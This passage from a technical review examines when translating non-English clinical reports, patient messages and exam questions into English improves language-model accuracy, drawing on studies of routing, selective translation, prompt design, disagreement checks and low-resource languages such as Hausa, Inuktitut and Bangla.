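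*No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026; not the RadM-Bench team) compared two prompts in ten languages. The first prompt has both the question and the instructions in the original language. The second has English instructions that tell the model to translate the question into English and then answer it. This differs from self-translation only in that the model can still see the original question when it answers. Both prompts were tested on Global-MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option exam questions per language, originally written in English. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the first prompt and then the second.

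| Language | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Change | Llama 3.3 70B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4 → 86.0 | −0.4 | 79.5 → 78.5 | −1.0 |
| Spanish | 86.4 → 86.8 | +0.4 | 82.4 → 80.6 | −1.8 |
| German | 84.6 → 85.5 | +0.9 | 79.7 → 76.9 | −2.8 |
| Indonesian | 85.3 → 86.0 | +0.7 | 79.6 → 78.6 | −1.0 |
| Hindi | 83.1 → 84.4 | +1.3 | 74.6 → 76.2 | +1.6 |
| Bengali | 79.9 → 83.0 | +3.1 | 69.8 → 72.9 | +3.1 |
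| Swahili | 71.7 → 79.2 | +7.5 | 67.1 → 69.8 | +2.7 |
| Sinhala | 72.0 → 80.0 | +8.0 | 54.4 → 67.0 | +12.6 |
| Yoruba | 39.0 → 61.6 | +22.6 | 23.9 → 43.0 | +19.1 |
| Korean | 36.1 → 84.8 | +48.7 | 60.5 → 76.5 | +16.0 |
| Average | 72.5 → 81.7 | +9.3 | 67.2 → 72.0 | +4.9 |

(The average changes come from unrounded figures.) Except in Korean, the results follow the familiar pattern. Translation made almost no difference to DeepSeek's results in the languages it reads well and helped a lot in Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba.

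A rule such as "translate Swahili but not German" has to be specific to a model, because translating German helped DeepSeek slightly and hurt Llama. The right choice may also depend on the test. On MMLU-ProX, a harder set with more answer options, translation lowered Llama's scores by about 6 points in Chinese, Spanish, German and Indonesian, and by 1.7 points in Swahili, where translation had helped on the easier set. Based on their Polish vignettes, Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues similarly suggest using Polish prompts for models with almost no language gap and testing translation for the others.

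### The Korean result

Korean accounts for just over half of DeepSeek's average gain, which falls from 9.3 points to 4.9 without it. Wu and colleagues take the Korean gap as a sign that the training data contained very little Korean, but their own preliminary test points to the prompt's instructions instead. The model scored 36.7% with the plain Korean prompt and 77.6% with another Korean prompt that told it to plan a strategy before answering. With English instructions and the question still in Korean, it scored 86.6%, the same as with translation, so it must have been able to read Korean.

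The preliminary results are captioned as coming from Llama 3.3 70B, which is almost certainly a mistake. In the paper's appendix, Llama scores 60.5% with the plain Korean prompt and 23.9% with the Yoruba one. The preliminary scores are 36.7% and 45.2%, much closer to DeepSeek's 36.1% and 39.0%. The small remaining differences are probably because the preliminary test covered only part of Global-MMLU.

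The low Korean score was most likely caused by a fault in the plain prompt or in the program that read the answers. The team translated its instructions with Google Translate, and those instructions require the last line of each answer to follow an exact format. If the Korean version led the model to write that line differently, the program would have marked correct answers wrong. DeepSeek also scored almost the same in Korean on the harder test (35.7%) as on the easier one (36.1%), although its scores with translation were five points apart, which would be odd if the problem were understanding the questions. Checking this explanation would require the raw answers.

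### By input

Even within one language, a model may answer some questions correctly only in English and others only in the original. DeepSeek answered 88.3% of the questions correctly in at least one of the two versions, so a program that picked the right answer whenever there was one would score 6.6 points higher than translating every question.

Wu and colleagues trained a small program to choose between two answers that DeepSeek produces in full for each question, one by each route. The program uses the question's language and subject, features of each answer's text such as rare words, grammar and sentence structure, and how many words the question, the reasoning and the final answer share. The shared words mattered most. They trained the program on a tenth of the questions, using only those that exactly one route had answered correctly.

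It scored 82.3%, which is 0.6 points better than always translating. Most of this small gain came from judging individual answers, since a simple rule that picks the better route for each language would have scored 81.8%. With Llama on MMLU-ProX the program did much better, reaching 58.5% when always translating gave 53.9% and never translating 53.6%. But there the simple rule would already have reached 57.3%. (Both rules use the test results themselves, which flatters them slightly.)

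The figure of 88.3% is not a realistic target, because it includes lucky guesses. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, but if it guesses twice independently, at least one guess is right

1 − (3/4)² = 44%

of the time, and nothing in the answers reveals which.

The program also takes more computation than either route, because it needs two complete answers to every question. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues tried asking the model in the preliminary test, before it answered, whether it would do better with a translation. That method scored 82.8%, below the 84.0% for always translating.

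Kang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B reason about the original question first, and translated the question only if the model seemed to have misread it. The reasoning often contains clues to a misreading, such as "This is confusing". To detect misreadings, a small network checks the model's internal numbers at the end of its reasoning. If it finds one, the model starts again with an English translation by GPT-4.1 at the beginning of its reasoning. The table shows accuracy on easy maths problems.

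| Language | Share translated | No translation | Selective translation | Everything translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.7% | 88.0 | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| Bengali | 26.1% | 83.2 | 86.7 | 90.4 |
| Telugu | 37.9% | 69.9 | 77.1 | 80.5 |
| Swahili | 86.4% | 29.3 | 81.3 | 85.3 |
| Average of ten languages | 19.3% | 81.1 | 88.0 | 89.4 |

Selective translation kept most of the benefit on these problems, but on science questions it raised the average only from 72.7 to 74.3, compared with 76.5 for translating everything. The detector's balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing, fell from 85.5% on these problems to 77.3% on science questions. Asking the model whether it had understood the question was a poor guide, with balanced accuracy of 61.6% and 59.3% respectively.

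This method also has to finish one round of reasoning before it can decide. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, instead trained the model to call a translator partway through its reasoning. For each training question, they ran the model four times with the original alone and four times with a correct English version added. They counted translation as useful if adding the English version produced at least two more right answers out of four. In the final stage of training, a wrong answer earned 0 points and a right answer normally earned 1. A right answer earned 1.1 if the model had called the translator when translation was useful, and 0.9 if it had called the translator when translation was not useful.

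Across four sets of maths and science questions, the untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 44.9% without translation and 55.4% when every question came with one. The trained version averaged 54.4% while translating 20.3% of the questions, and the earlier detector averaged 52.7% while translating 35.5%. The comparison slightly favours the trained model, because ordinary training without a translator also raised the average, to 46.0%. Nobody tested the trained model with a translation of every question.

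At the prices the paper uses, the trained model cost $0.00178 per question, compared with $0.00385 for translating everything and $0.00191 for translating nothing. It was cheaper than no translation because training had also shortened its reasoning.

The model also learned more than which languages it was weak in. In Yoruba, which was not among the training languages, it called the translator for 61.3% of the questions that the original model could solve only with translation, and for 22.8% of those the original model could solve without it. But it still often failed to call the translator when it should have. It solved 56.3% of the easy Yoruba problems, compared with 78.4% when all of them were translated.

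A hospital would find this method hard to copy because the training needs a correct English version of each question, which hospital records lack, and GPT-4.1 is an outside service. The method also depends on the model detecting when it has misunderstood the text. A model may well detect that it can't follow a Yoruba maths problem, but it may misread a single abbreviation in a Dutch report without detecting the error.

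### English instructions above the original text

The second prompt in the routing study differs from the first in having both English instructions and a translation step. The preliminary test also included a prompt with only one of these changes, so it can separate their effects.

| Language | Everything in the original language | English instructions, original question | English instructions, model translates first |
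|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| German | 88.2 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Bengali | 83.1 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| Sinhala | 75.3 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| Swahili | 75.5 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| Yoruba | 45.2 | 64.4 | 64.0 |
| Korean | 36.7 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Average of ten languages | 75.4 | 83.7 | 84.0 |

Leaving out Korean, the English instructions raised the average by 3.7 points, and the translation step added only 0.2. Direct inference on a hospital record would normally use the setup in the middle column, so translating made almost no difference on average for this model, with a gain of 1.9 points in Sinhala and a loss of 1.3 in Chinese. However, DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning before answering, and reasoning models often restate a question in English without being told to. Some scores in the middle column may therefore already reflect translation, and a model that answers immediately could gain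 more from an explicit translation step.

An epilepsy study at the University of Tübingen, *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* (Dani, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It used 1,269 short descriptions of seizures from published cases. Where a seizure starts in the brain affects what the patient does or feels. Repeated chewing, for example, suggests the temporal lobe. The model had to estimate how likely the seizures were to have started in each of seven brain regions. The right answer was the region whose surgical removal had stopped the patient's seizures.

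The team used DeepL to translate the English descriptions into French, Spanish and Chinese, and tested GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023. With English instructions and foreign-language descriptions, GPT-4 scored 1.9 points lower than in English and Mixtral 2.4 points lower, but neither drop was statistically significant. When the instructions were in the foreign language too, GPT-4 stayed within 1.4 points of its English score, but Mixtral scored 8 points lower.

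The English originals are in effect a perfect translation, so translating the descriptions back into English could hardly have gained more than 2 points on this task. That gap includes any mistakes DeepL made when it produced the foreign versions. Real notes by French or Chinese doctors could be harder to read.

The result was similar on the Swiss medical exam questions, which professionals had translated into each language. Strasser and colleagues found that English instructions generally worked better than instructions in the question's language, but the best models did about equally well with either.

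*Combining Clinician Expertise with Prompt Engineering enhances Small Language Models Reliability* reports a different result on real records. Llama 3.1 extracted facts about cancer patients from Italian records, with instructions in Italian or English. Without solved examples in the prompt, accuracy on smoking history was 72% with Italian instructions and 48% with English ones. With solved examples, it was 82% and 59%. Italian instructions also did better on bone metastases when the prompt included examples, but English instructions did better without examples on PD-L1, a tumour protein that helps doctors choose a treatment (92% compared with 76%). For several other fields, the language of the instructions made no significant difference.

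One possible reason is that Italian instructions use the same words as the records, so the model can match them directly, just as the phrase "splinter infarct" helped Llama find that term in translated Dutch reports. An extraction prompt is easy to test in both languages because changing the instructions doesn't alter the patient's text.

### Which parts of the prompt to translate

Mondshine and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, with 35 languages and all 24 combinations of English and source language. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo most fully, and also Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mixtral 8x7B and BLOOMZ, a small multilingual model. There were four tasks:

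- answering a question with words taken from a passage;
- finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text;
- summarising a news article;
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

The best combination beat full pre-translation in 92% of the languages tested and beat a prompt entirely in the source language in 90%. These figures exaggerate the benefit because the best combination was chosen after seeing the scores. Each score rests on 250 examples, which gives a standard error of about 3 points for a score near 70%. Even if all 24 combinations were equally good, the highest score would usually be several points above the average, though the effect is smaller when every combination uses the same examples. A few gains are far too large to explain this way. In Telugu, the best score for answering questions was 0.53, about three times the score of either full pre-translation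 or a prompt entirely in Telugu.

The results for single parts of the prompt are more useful, because they average over many combinations. Leaving the passage in the source language mattered most in the first two tasks, where its average correlations with scoring well were 0.33 and 0.32. The correlations were about 70% higher in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. For summaries and sentence pairs, the language of the text made almost no difference. Extracting fields from a medical report is more like the first two tasks, so this is some evidence for leaving the report untranslated.

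Part of the effect comes from scoring, though. The answer key contained the exact source-language words, so answers from a model that had read English text often had to be translated back before the comparison. The same problem affected the word-marking tasks in the Dutch benchmark. It would not affect a yes/no field or a tumour size.

The other parts of the prompt mattered less. English instructions worked slightly better. Solved examples usually helped, and for the two extraction tasks they worked better in the source language. For summaries in low-resource languages, GPT-3.5 did better when it wrote in English and Google Translate converted the summary to the source language. BLOOMZ was an exception to the approach, since it did best when the entire prompt was in one language.

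Models did not always write in the language the prompt asked for, which makes the results for output language less reliable. GPT-3.5 used the requested language in only 56% of its answers to the questions about passages and 60% of its answers in the name-finding task. All four models are also old. *How and Where to Translate?* (2025), a smaller test on Hindi and French prompts, also found that the effects differed by model, though every model did worse when it had to write in Hindi.

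### Giving the model both versions

A hospital could also put the original report and its translation in the same prompt. In principle this removes the main danger of translating. Because the translation t(X) is made from the original X, the pair holds exactly as much information about the answer Y as the original alone:

I(X, t(X); Y) = I(X; Y)

A model given both versions may still rely on a fluent mistranslation over an original it handles less well. Adding a translation also makes the prompt longer. For Arabic exam questions, it would lengthen the text by roughly two-thirds.

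Wu and colleagues, Kang and colleagues, and Kang and Kim all tested translation with the original question still in the prompt, so the gains they found are evidence for combined prompts. But none of them also tested the English alone, so their results can't show that the original helped. A test on hospital records would be more informative, because the original could then supply details that the translation had dropped, such as a patient's sex or a local term.

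### Using disagreement as a warning

If a hospital runs both routes separately instead of combining them in one prompt, it can compare the answers and send the cases that differ to a person. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes this rule for deciding whether to remove online posts. A program runs the same model on an English post and on a version that mixes in another language, and sends the post to a human reviewer if the two decisions differ. The method needs no training. The second version could come from a translator, although the paper does not test that step or estimate its cost.

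The routing study's scores show how much such a rule might achieve. In Swahili, DeepSeek was right on 71.7% of questions with the original prompt and 79.2% with translation, and at least one answer was right on 85.3%. Both answers were therefore right on

71.7 + 79.2 − 85.3 = 65.6%

of the questions, exactly one was right on 19.7%, and both were wrong on 14.7%. The rule would send at least 19.7% of the questions to a person. Even if the two wrong answers always matched, 65.6 / (65.6 + 14.7) = 81.7% of the remaining answers would be right, slightly more than the 79.2% from translating everything. The true figure is probably higher, since two wrong answers will often differ. In German, the rule would flag at least 12.3% of the questions and raise accuracy on the rest from 85.5% to at least 90.0%.

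*MKA* (Duwal, 2025) used agreement across languages to decide when a model should decline to answer. Accuracy improved by 71.2% over the baseline in Bengali and by 15.5% in English, though the benefit varied by model and language.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so disagreement between answers does not always mean a mistranslation. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same factual questions ten times in several languages. Some questions came from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. When asked in Hindi when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded, Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably gave the right year, 1992. In other languages, its answers varied but centred on about the right year. For roughly 90% of questions of this kind, the average of ten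 answers was practically the same in the original language as in the others. Combining several answers improved scores by up to 12 points.

The models answered these questions from memory, so the finding may not apply when a model misreads a report. But it suggests running each route several times before attributing a disagreement to the translation, which makes the check more expensive.

Matching answers can also be wrong, since a model that doesn't know a Chinese treatment guideline may make the same mistake in both languages. Comparing answers works better for extraction, where many errors come from the translation itself. In the Rotterdam report with the sides swapped, the Dutch and English routes would have given different answers about which side had shrunk more. The reviewer would then need to read the Dutch to find out which answer was right.

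## Consequences for underserved languages

A language can be underserved in two ways. Current models read Dutch, Czech and Hungarian well, but hospitals that use these languages have few ready-made tools and few tests for choosing a model they can trust. In Hausa, Yoruba or Inuktitut, many models cannot follow the text at all. Translating into English mainly helps with this second problem, so it can help a clinic in northern Nigeria much more than a hospital in Budapest. However, translation systems tend to be worst in the languages that models read worst.

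### Dutch, Czech and Hungarian

In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) tested 15 open-weight models on reports from hospitals in the Netherlands, Britain and the Czech Republic, all in their original language. The table shows the best score on each set of reports, averaged over the fields, and how well the human annotators agreed with one another.

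| Reports | Language | Number | Best score | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver tumours | Dutch | 289 | 0.95 | one annotator only |
| Colorectal cancer spread to the liver | Dutch | 864 | 0.89 | one annotator only |
| Neurodegenerative disease | Dutch | 948 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Melanoma | Dutch | 1,252 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Soft-tissue tumours | Dutch | 327 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Soft-tissue tumours | English | 300 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
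| Sarcoma | Czech | 80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The soft-tissue reports come closest to a comparison between languages. The best score was 0.06 lower in Dutch than in English, but annotator agreement was also 0.05 lower. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the reports or the labelling rather than from how well the models handle Dutch.

A score that matches the level of annotator agreement does not quite mean that a model is as good as an expert. The models were scored against the annotators' consensus, while the agreement figure compares the annotators' work before they reached that consensus, so it includes the mistakes of both. The best scores are also slightly inflated because each is the highest of 90 combinations of model and prompt.

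Small models, with 4 to 40 billion parameters, did about as well as the largest (0.77 against 0.78), and models adapted to medicine did worse (0.73). Dividing the task into short questions, with later ones depending on earlier answers, raised scores by 12.7% over a plain zero-shot prompt. A Dutch hospital could try this approach before considering a translator.

The Hungarian evidence comes from one large test, reported in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)* (Posta, Figler and colleagues, 2026). The team ran a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on their institution's own servers and gave it English instructions and 2,073 Hungarian pathology reports. They compared its answers with a database that clinical experts had filled in by hand.

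| Field | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Sex | 99.5% |
| Year of surgery | 98.1% |
| Organ | 95.8% |
| T stage (size and spread of the main tumour) | 95.6% |
| N stage (spread to lymph nodes) | 92.4% |
| Type of tumour | 87.5% |
| Tumour size | 78.1% |

Some mismatches are not real errors. If the database had "adenocarcinoma" and the model gave the more exact "pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma", the answer counted as wrong. At least 83.5% of the answers on tumour size were within 5 mm of the database value. The accuracy figures also leave out reports with no database entry, and more than half the T stages had none.

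The team did not try translation, so its net effect in Hungarian is unknown. But for the first four fields in the table, even a perfect translation could add fewer than five points.

Underserved languages lack reports with known answers more than they lack capable models. Spaanderman and colleagues had only 80 Czech reports and needed nine people to annotate them. The Hungarian team could test its system because colleagues had already spent years building a database. A hospital without such a database cannot check how well a model works on either the original reports or their translations, and translating the reports would not provide the missing answers.

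### Hausa questions about malaria and tuberculosis

For *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 health questions in English, and a fluent speaker wrote Hausa versions. One question asks whether a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months can stop treatment. The standard course lasts six months, and stopping early is a main cause of drug resistance. The study tested six models. Five had 4 to 9 billion parameters and ran locally, and the sixth was a much stronger Gemini model accessed over the internet.

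Two Hausa speakers without clinical training scored the answers against Nigeria's treatment guidelines. A correct answer earned 2 points, a partially correct one 1, a wrong or unintelligible one 0, and a harmful one −1. The local models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The second scorer gave them a Hausa average of 0.18, but by either score they were close to useless in that language.

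The models failed in different ways. MedGemma 4B timed out on most of the Hausa questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili, an unrelated language, and BioMistral produced text whose language the scorers could not identify. Gemma 2 9B often refused to answer but still had the best average of the five models, at 0.67.

A fluent answer that recommends the wrong drug is more dangerous than an answer in the wrong language, which a patient would at least notice. The first scorer judged 38% of the local models' Hausa answers harmful, compared with 5% in English. The Hausa figure drops to 25% under a rule the team adopted later, which counts an unintelligible answer as harmful only if the question describes an emergency.

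Gemini scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and Gabriel and colleagues conclude that Hausa itself is not the obstacle. The team excluded failed calls, and the five local models account for 120 of the 128 scored answers, so that conclusion rests on only eight answers from Gemini. The published averages for each disease are consistent only if all eight Gemini answers were about tuberculosis, four in each language. On those same questions, the local models averaged 1.60 in English and 0.05 in Hausa.

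Other evidence on strong models is mixed. Proprietary models lost only a few points in Swahili and Zulu on HealMed, but Yao and colleagues found large gaps on requests written by speakers of African languages.

The team did not test translation, but the English scores show roughly how much it could achieve. If a translator turned the Hausa questions into perfect English, the local models should score about 1.57, as they did on the English questions. Their answers would be in English, so the clinic would have to translate them back into Hausa for the patient.

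### A purpose-built translator for Inuktitut

Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, has so little text online that its speakers cannot expect a general model to learn it. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) measured each language's resource level by counting its words in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web pages. They recommend translation for languages with up to 5 million words, which they treat as extremely low-resource, and further training of an existing model for languages with between 5 million and 2 billion words.

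Three OpenAI models did well on the English version of Global MMLU-Lite, a set of general-knowledge exam questions, but lost more than half their accuracy on an Inuktitut version translated by human experts. Translating the Inuktitut questions into English first raised accuracy by 14.6 points for GPT-4o, 14.4 for GPT-4.1 and 11.5 for GPT-5, which probably recovered less than half of the loss. The test favours translation because its questions come from an English set.

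Those gains depended on a translator that the team built and trained on children's books, news articles, the proceedings of Nunavut's legislature and synthetic sentence pairs. The table shows average BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation.

| Translator | Inuktitut to English | English to Inuktitut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 with five sample translations | 14.8 | 5.6 |
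| Azure Translator, Microsoft's commercial service | 29.2 | 11.9 |
| Purpose-built system | 32.8 | 16.3 |

Self-translation would work badly for Inuktitut, because GPT-5 translates it far worse than the small dedicated system does. Azure, the commercial service, came much closer to that system, so a clinic that could not build its own translator might still gain something from using Azure.

The exam is multiple choice, so the models only had to pick a letter. A system that gave advice would also need to translate English into Inuktitut. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because BLEU tends to be low for languages like Inuktitut that pack a lot into one long word, but a score of 16.3 still allows for many mistakes.

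### Patients' messages in India and Bangladesh

Translation has had fairer tests on health questions in South Asia, where people often type their own language in Latin letters. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) used WhatsApp messages that mothers and carers had sent to an Indian maternal-health charity in Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi or Nepali. The models had to classify each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or lacking enough information to tell. GPT-4o translated the messages, and the scores are weighted F1, in per cent.

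| Message | Version the model read | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its native script | Original | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| | English translation | 77.9 | 75.1 |
| In Latin letters | Original | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| | English translation | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| | Rewritten in native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Translation into English lowered Qwen's score by about 3 points on the messages in native script and made almost no difference to GPT-4o's. It helped both models on the messages in Latin letters, but rewriting those messages in native script helped at least as much. Khullar and colleagues think that rewriting keeps more of the clinical meaning than translation does. Its advantage over translation is only about one point on 1,774 messages, which could be chance.

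On the messages in Latin letters, a prompt that told the model to rewrite each message in native script and then reason step by step raised GPT-4o's overall score from 75.9 to 77.7, but the share of emergencies it caught fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. A charity that looked only at the overall score would have chosen the more dangerous system. When the prompt was used only on messages that the model had first marked as too vague, GPT-4o caught 69.3% of emergencies, and only 24% of messages needed the extra step.

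The Bangla results show a sharper division between weak and strong models. For *BanTMedQA*, Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people in Bangladesh had posted in Facebook groups and had doctors write the correct answers. They then rewrote the questions that were in Latin letters, once in standard Bangla and once in English. Every model always answered in English, so differences in its results between versions reflect how well it understood the question.

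With the English version, Llama 3.2 11B rose from 29.5 to 54.3 out of 100, MedGemma 4B from 29.6 to 51.6 and Qwen3-VL 8B from 48.9 to 61.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse. GPT-5 Mini gained about 9 points when GPT-4.1 Mini graded the answers, but 22 when physicians rated a sample of 200 questions. MedGemma gained almost exactly as much from standard Bangla as from English, so the spelling caused its difficulty. Converting the script changes the text less than translating it does, so it is less likely to introduce errors.

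*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a study in Rwanda in which community health workers wrote questions in Kinyarwanda. For part of the study, researchers translated the questions into English with a machine translation system that linguists had checked. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* reports that Gemini 2 averaged 4.56 out of 5 when prompted in English, 0.83 points above local general practitioners. The evaluators seem to have preferred its longer, more structured answers. The health workers would still need those answers in Kinyarwanda, which one of the five models, Meditron-70B, could not write.

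### How well translation systems handle these languages

*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) includes some of Gemini's translations from Nigerian Fulfulde, a West African language, into English. Gemini translated the Fulfulde for "are you having any shortness of breath?" as "Is it okay if your breath runs out?" It described a patient worried about chest pain as someone whose heart "is aching" and who is "very troubled". A model that sorts messages by urgency could easily mistake the second translation for an expression of grief.

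Translation quality also depends on the direction, and the gap between directions varies by language. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), translating from English or French into African languages is notably harder for models than the other tasks it covers. On *AfriScience-MT* (2026), a test on scientific text, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Meta's open NLLB system scored 46.0 from Yoruba into English but 13.0 from English into Yoruba. In Hausa the two directions were almost equal, at 57.5 and 59.4.

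Checking for missing text can also fail to catch translation errors in low-resource languages. When medical experts rated Yang and colleagues' translations from English, the Yoruba versions scored 4.85 out of 5 for completeness but only 3.74 for accuracy. The Swahili versions scored 4.53 for completeness and 4.41 for accuracy.

*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results. Four strong models translated 22 English patient documents into eight languages and then back into English, and a program scored how closely the result matched the original in meaning. Tagalog and Haitian Creole scored as well as Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese (0.952 against 0.948 on average).

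Round-trip translation can hide mistakes, though, and a similarity score can stay high even if "left" becomes "right". When the team instead compared the translations with professional ones, the low-resource languages scored lower, at 0.837 against 0.879. No bilingual person checked the translations. The documents were carefully written leaflets on cancer and vaccines, which are much easier to translate than a patient's message or a doctor's notes.

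For a system that gives advice, the earlier condition for translating (p × e > o) needs another term, q, the probability that the advice survives translation back:

p × e × q > o

Suppose, using invented figures, that the key fact survives translation into English with probability p = 0.90, the model answers correctly in English with probability e = 0.95, and the answer survives translation back into the patient's language with probability q = 0.85. The patient then gets a correct answer about 73% of the time (p × e × q). That is much better than a local model that gets 10% of answers right when working directly in Hausa (o = 0.10), but worse than a strong model that gets 85% right (o = 0.85). Extracting a tumour size or sorting messages by urgency needs no translation back, so q is 1 and translation is more likely to help.

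### Privacy, cost and delay

After testing Polish vignettes, Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues warned that translating first raises concerns about privacy and delay as well as translation error. The Hungarian system avoids the privacy problem by running every step on the institution's servers, but it would lose that protection if it used an outside translation service.

The same privacy problem arises without translation if the only model that can read the language is an outside service. In the Hausa study, the models a clinic could run itself failed, and the one that succeeded ran on Google's computers. A clinic willing to send patients' words to an outside translator could send them straight to the stronger model and skip two translations. For privacy, translation makes most sense when the translator also runs locally.

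Translating on modest hardware may be feasible for more languages than one might expect. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) describes training a one-billion-parameter Llama model, small enough for such hardware, to translate African languages. In Twi, a language of Ghana, the model scored 46.8 on a measure of matching characters and words, compared with 31.5 for Google Translate. The test used general sentences, so a clinic would still have to check how well the model translates medical vocabulary.

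Translation is also slow, because a model writes its output one token at a time. The Hungarian reports had a median length of 3,926 tokens, and the model's answers had a median of 63. If the English version were half as long in tokens, the same model would have to write about 2,000 tokens per report before it could start answering, roughly 30 times the length of a typical answer. The system currently handles each report in 14 seconds. The delay may not matter for an archive processed overnight, but the extra computing still costs money.

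Translation delay matters more in conversation. *AFP assistant*, a polio chatbot for Ethiopian communities, was designed to work directly in Amharic and Afaan Oromo, partly because an external translation step could lengthen response times. It detects the language of each question and searches documents in that language.

### Adapting a model to the language

The alternative to translating the text is to train the model further to read the language better. Zamir and colleagues did this for Chichewa, the main everyday language of Malawi, and Māori. They started from Google's Gemma 3 and trained it on equal parts of Chichewa or Māori web text, English text, and English text machine-translated into that language. Then they trained it to follow instructions and merged its weights with those of the original Gemma, which preserved its ability in other languages. The table gives average scores over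 12 tests.

| Model | Chichewa | Māori |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 36.9 | 37.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, adapted | 50.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44.5 | 42.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, adapted | 55.5 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9 | 45.5 |

The adapted 4B model did better than an unadapted model almost seven times its size. Nine of the 12 tests and a third of the training text were machine-translated, so the models may have gained partly by getting used to that kind of prose. But scores also rose on the exam questions that professionals translated, where the 12B model went from 55.0 to 66.2 in Chichewa and from 43.5 to 52.5 in Māori.

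*Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) compares adaptation with translation for medical questions in Arabic. It tests Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model, on four sets of exam questions originally written in Arabic. The researchers found that the right answer often appeared in the model's middle layers and then disappeared before the output. They therefore trained only some of its layers, pushing its internal predictions for each Arabic question towards those for an English translation of the same question.

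| Route | MedAraBench | MedArabiQ | AraSTEM | ArabicMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic question, original model | 52.6 | 51.5 | 62.6 | 55.2 |
| English translation, original model | 57.8 | 54.0 | 71.5 | 56.8 |
| Arabic question, ordinary further training | 42.6 | 42.0 | 45.5 | 36.3 |
| Arabic question, targeted training | 62.1 | 60.0 | 65.1 | 61.6 |
| Arabic question, Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 89.4 | 74.1 |

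The adapted model beat translation on three of the four tests, and it needs no translator after training. Translation was clearly better on the fourth, AraSTEM. Adaptation can also make a model worse, as ordinary further training on the same questions did. A hospital allowed to use a much stronger model would gain more from doing so than from either method.

A model built for a region may also fail on the way people there write. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, tested N-ATLAS, an open Nigerian model that supports Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. It correctly diagnosed 17 of 20 invented cases in standard English and 11 in Nigerian Pidgin. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such adaptation, correctly diagnosed 16 in standard English and 13 in Pidgin. Twenty cases are too few to rank the two models, but the results are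 reason enough for a clinic to test a local model on its own patients' language before relying on it.

### Access now or investment in the language

The case for translation is strongest for the smallest languages. Zamir and colleagues consider it currently infeasible to build Inuktitut directly into a language model because too little text exists. A translation system needs far less data, and its operators can pair it with a better English-reading model each year without rebuilding it. Speakers might otherwise wait decades for a model that reads their language directly.

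Others see a danger in treating translation as the solution. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* criticises Arabic medical models trained on translated English data for adopting clinical norms from English-speaking countries. The review *Natural Language Processing Technologies for Public Health in Africa* points out that most of the continent's more than 2,000 languages have few or no digital resources, so their speakers benefit less from language technology. If health services translate everything into English, they have less reason to pay for data, tests and models in the languages their patients use.

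The missing data is often quite specific. *KinyaMed* (2026), which presents a system for judging how urgent a patient's message is, notes that 481 million tokens of general Kinyarwanda text are available, but not the 3,000 clinical sentences it needs, written by different people in a patient's own voice. Translating English sentences would not supply them, because the result would show how a translator describes a fever, not how a Rwandan mother does. For the same reason, native speakers wrote the questions for the test *NaijaFacts* (2026) in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin before anyone translated them into English.

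The disagreement depends on whether translation crowds out this work, and nobody seems to have measured that. The Inuktitut project is a counterexample, since building the translator led the team to collect new paired text with the Government of Nunavut and to pay for a human-translated exam. Translated text also helped the Chichewa model, though native text accounted for most of the gain. Native web text alone raised the 4B version's average from 40.0 to 48.8, cleaning that text and adding English brought it to 49.6, and adding machine-translated text brought it to 51.8.

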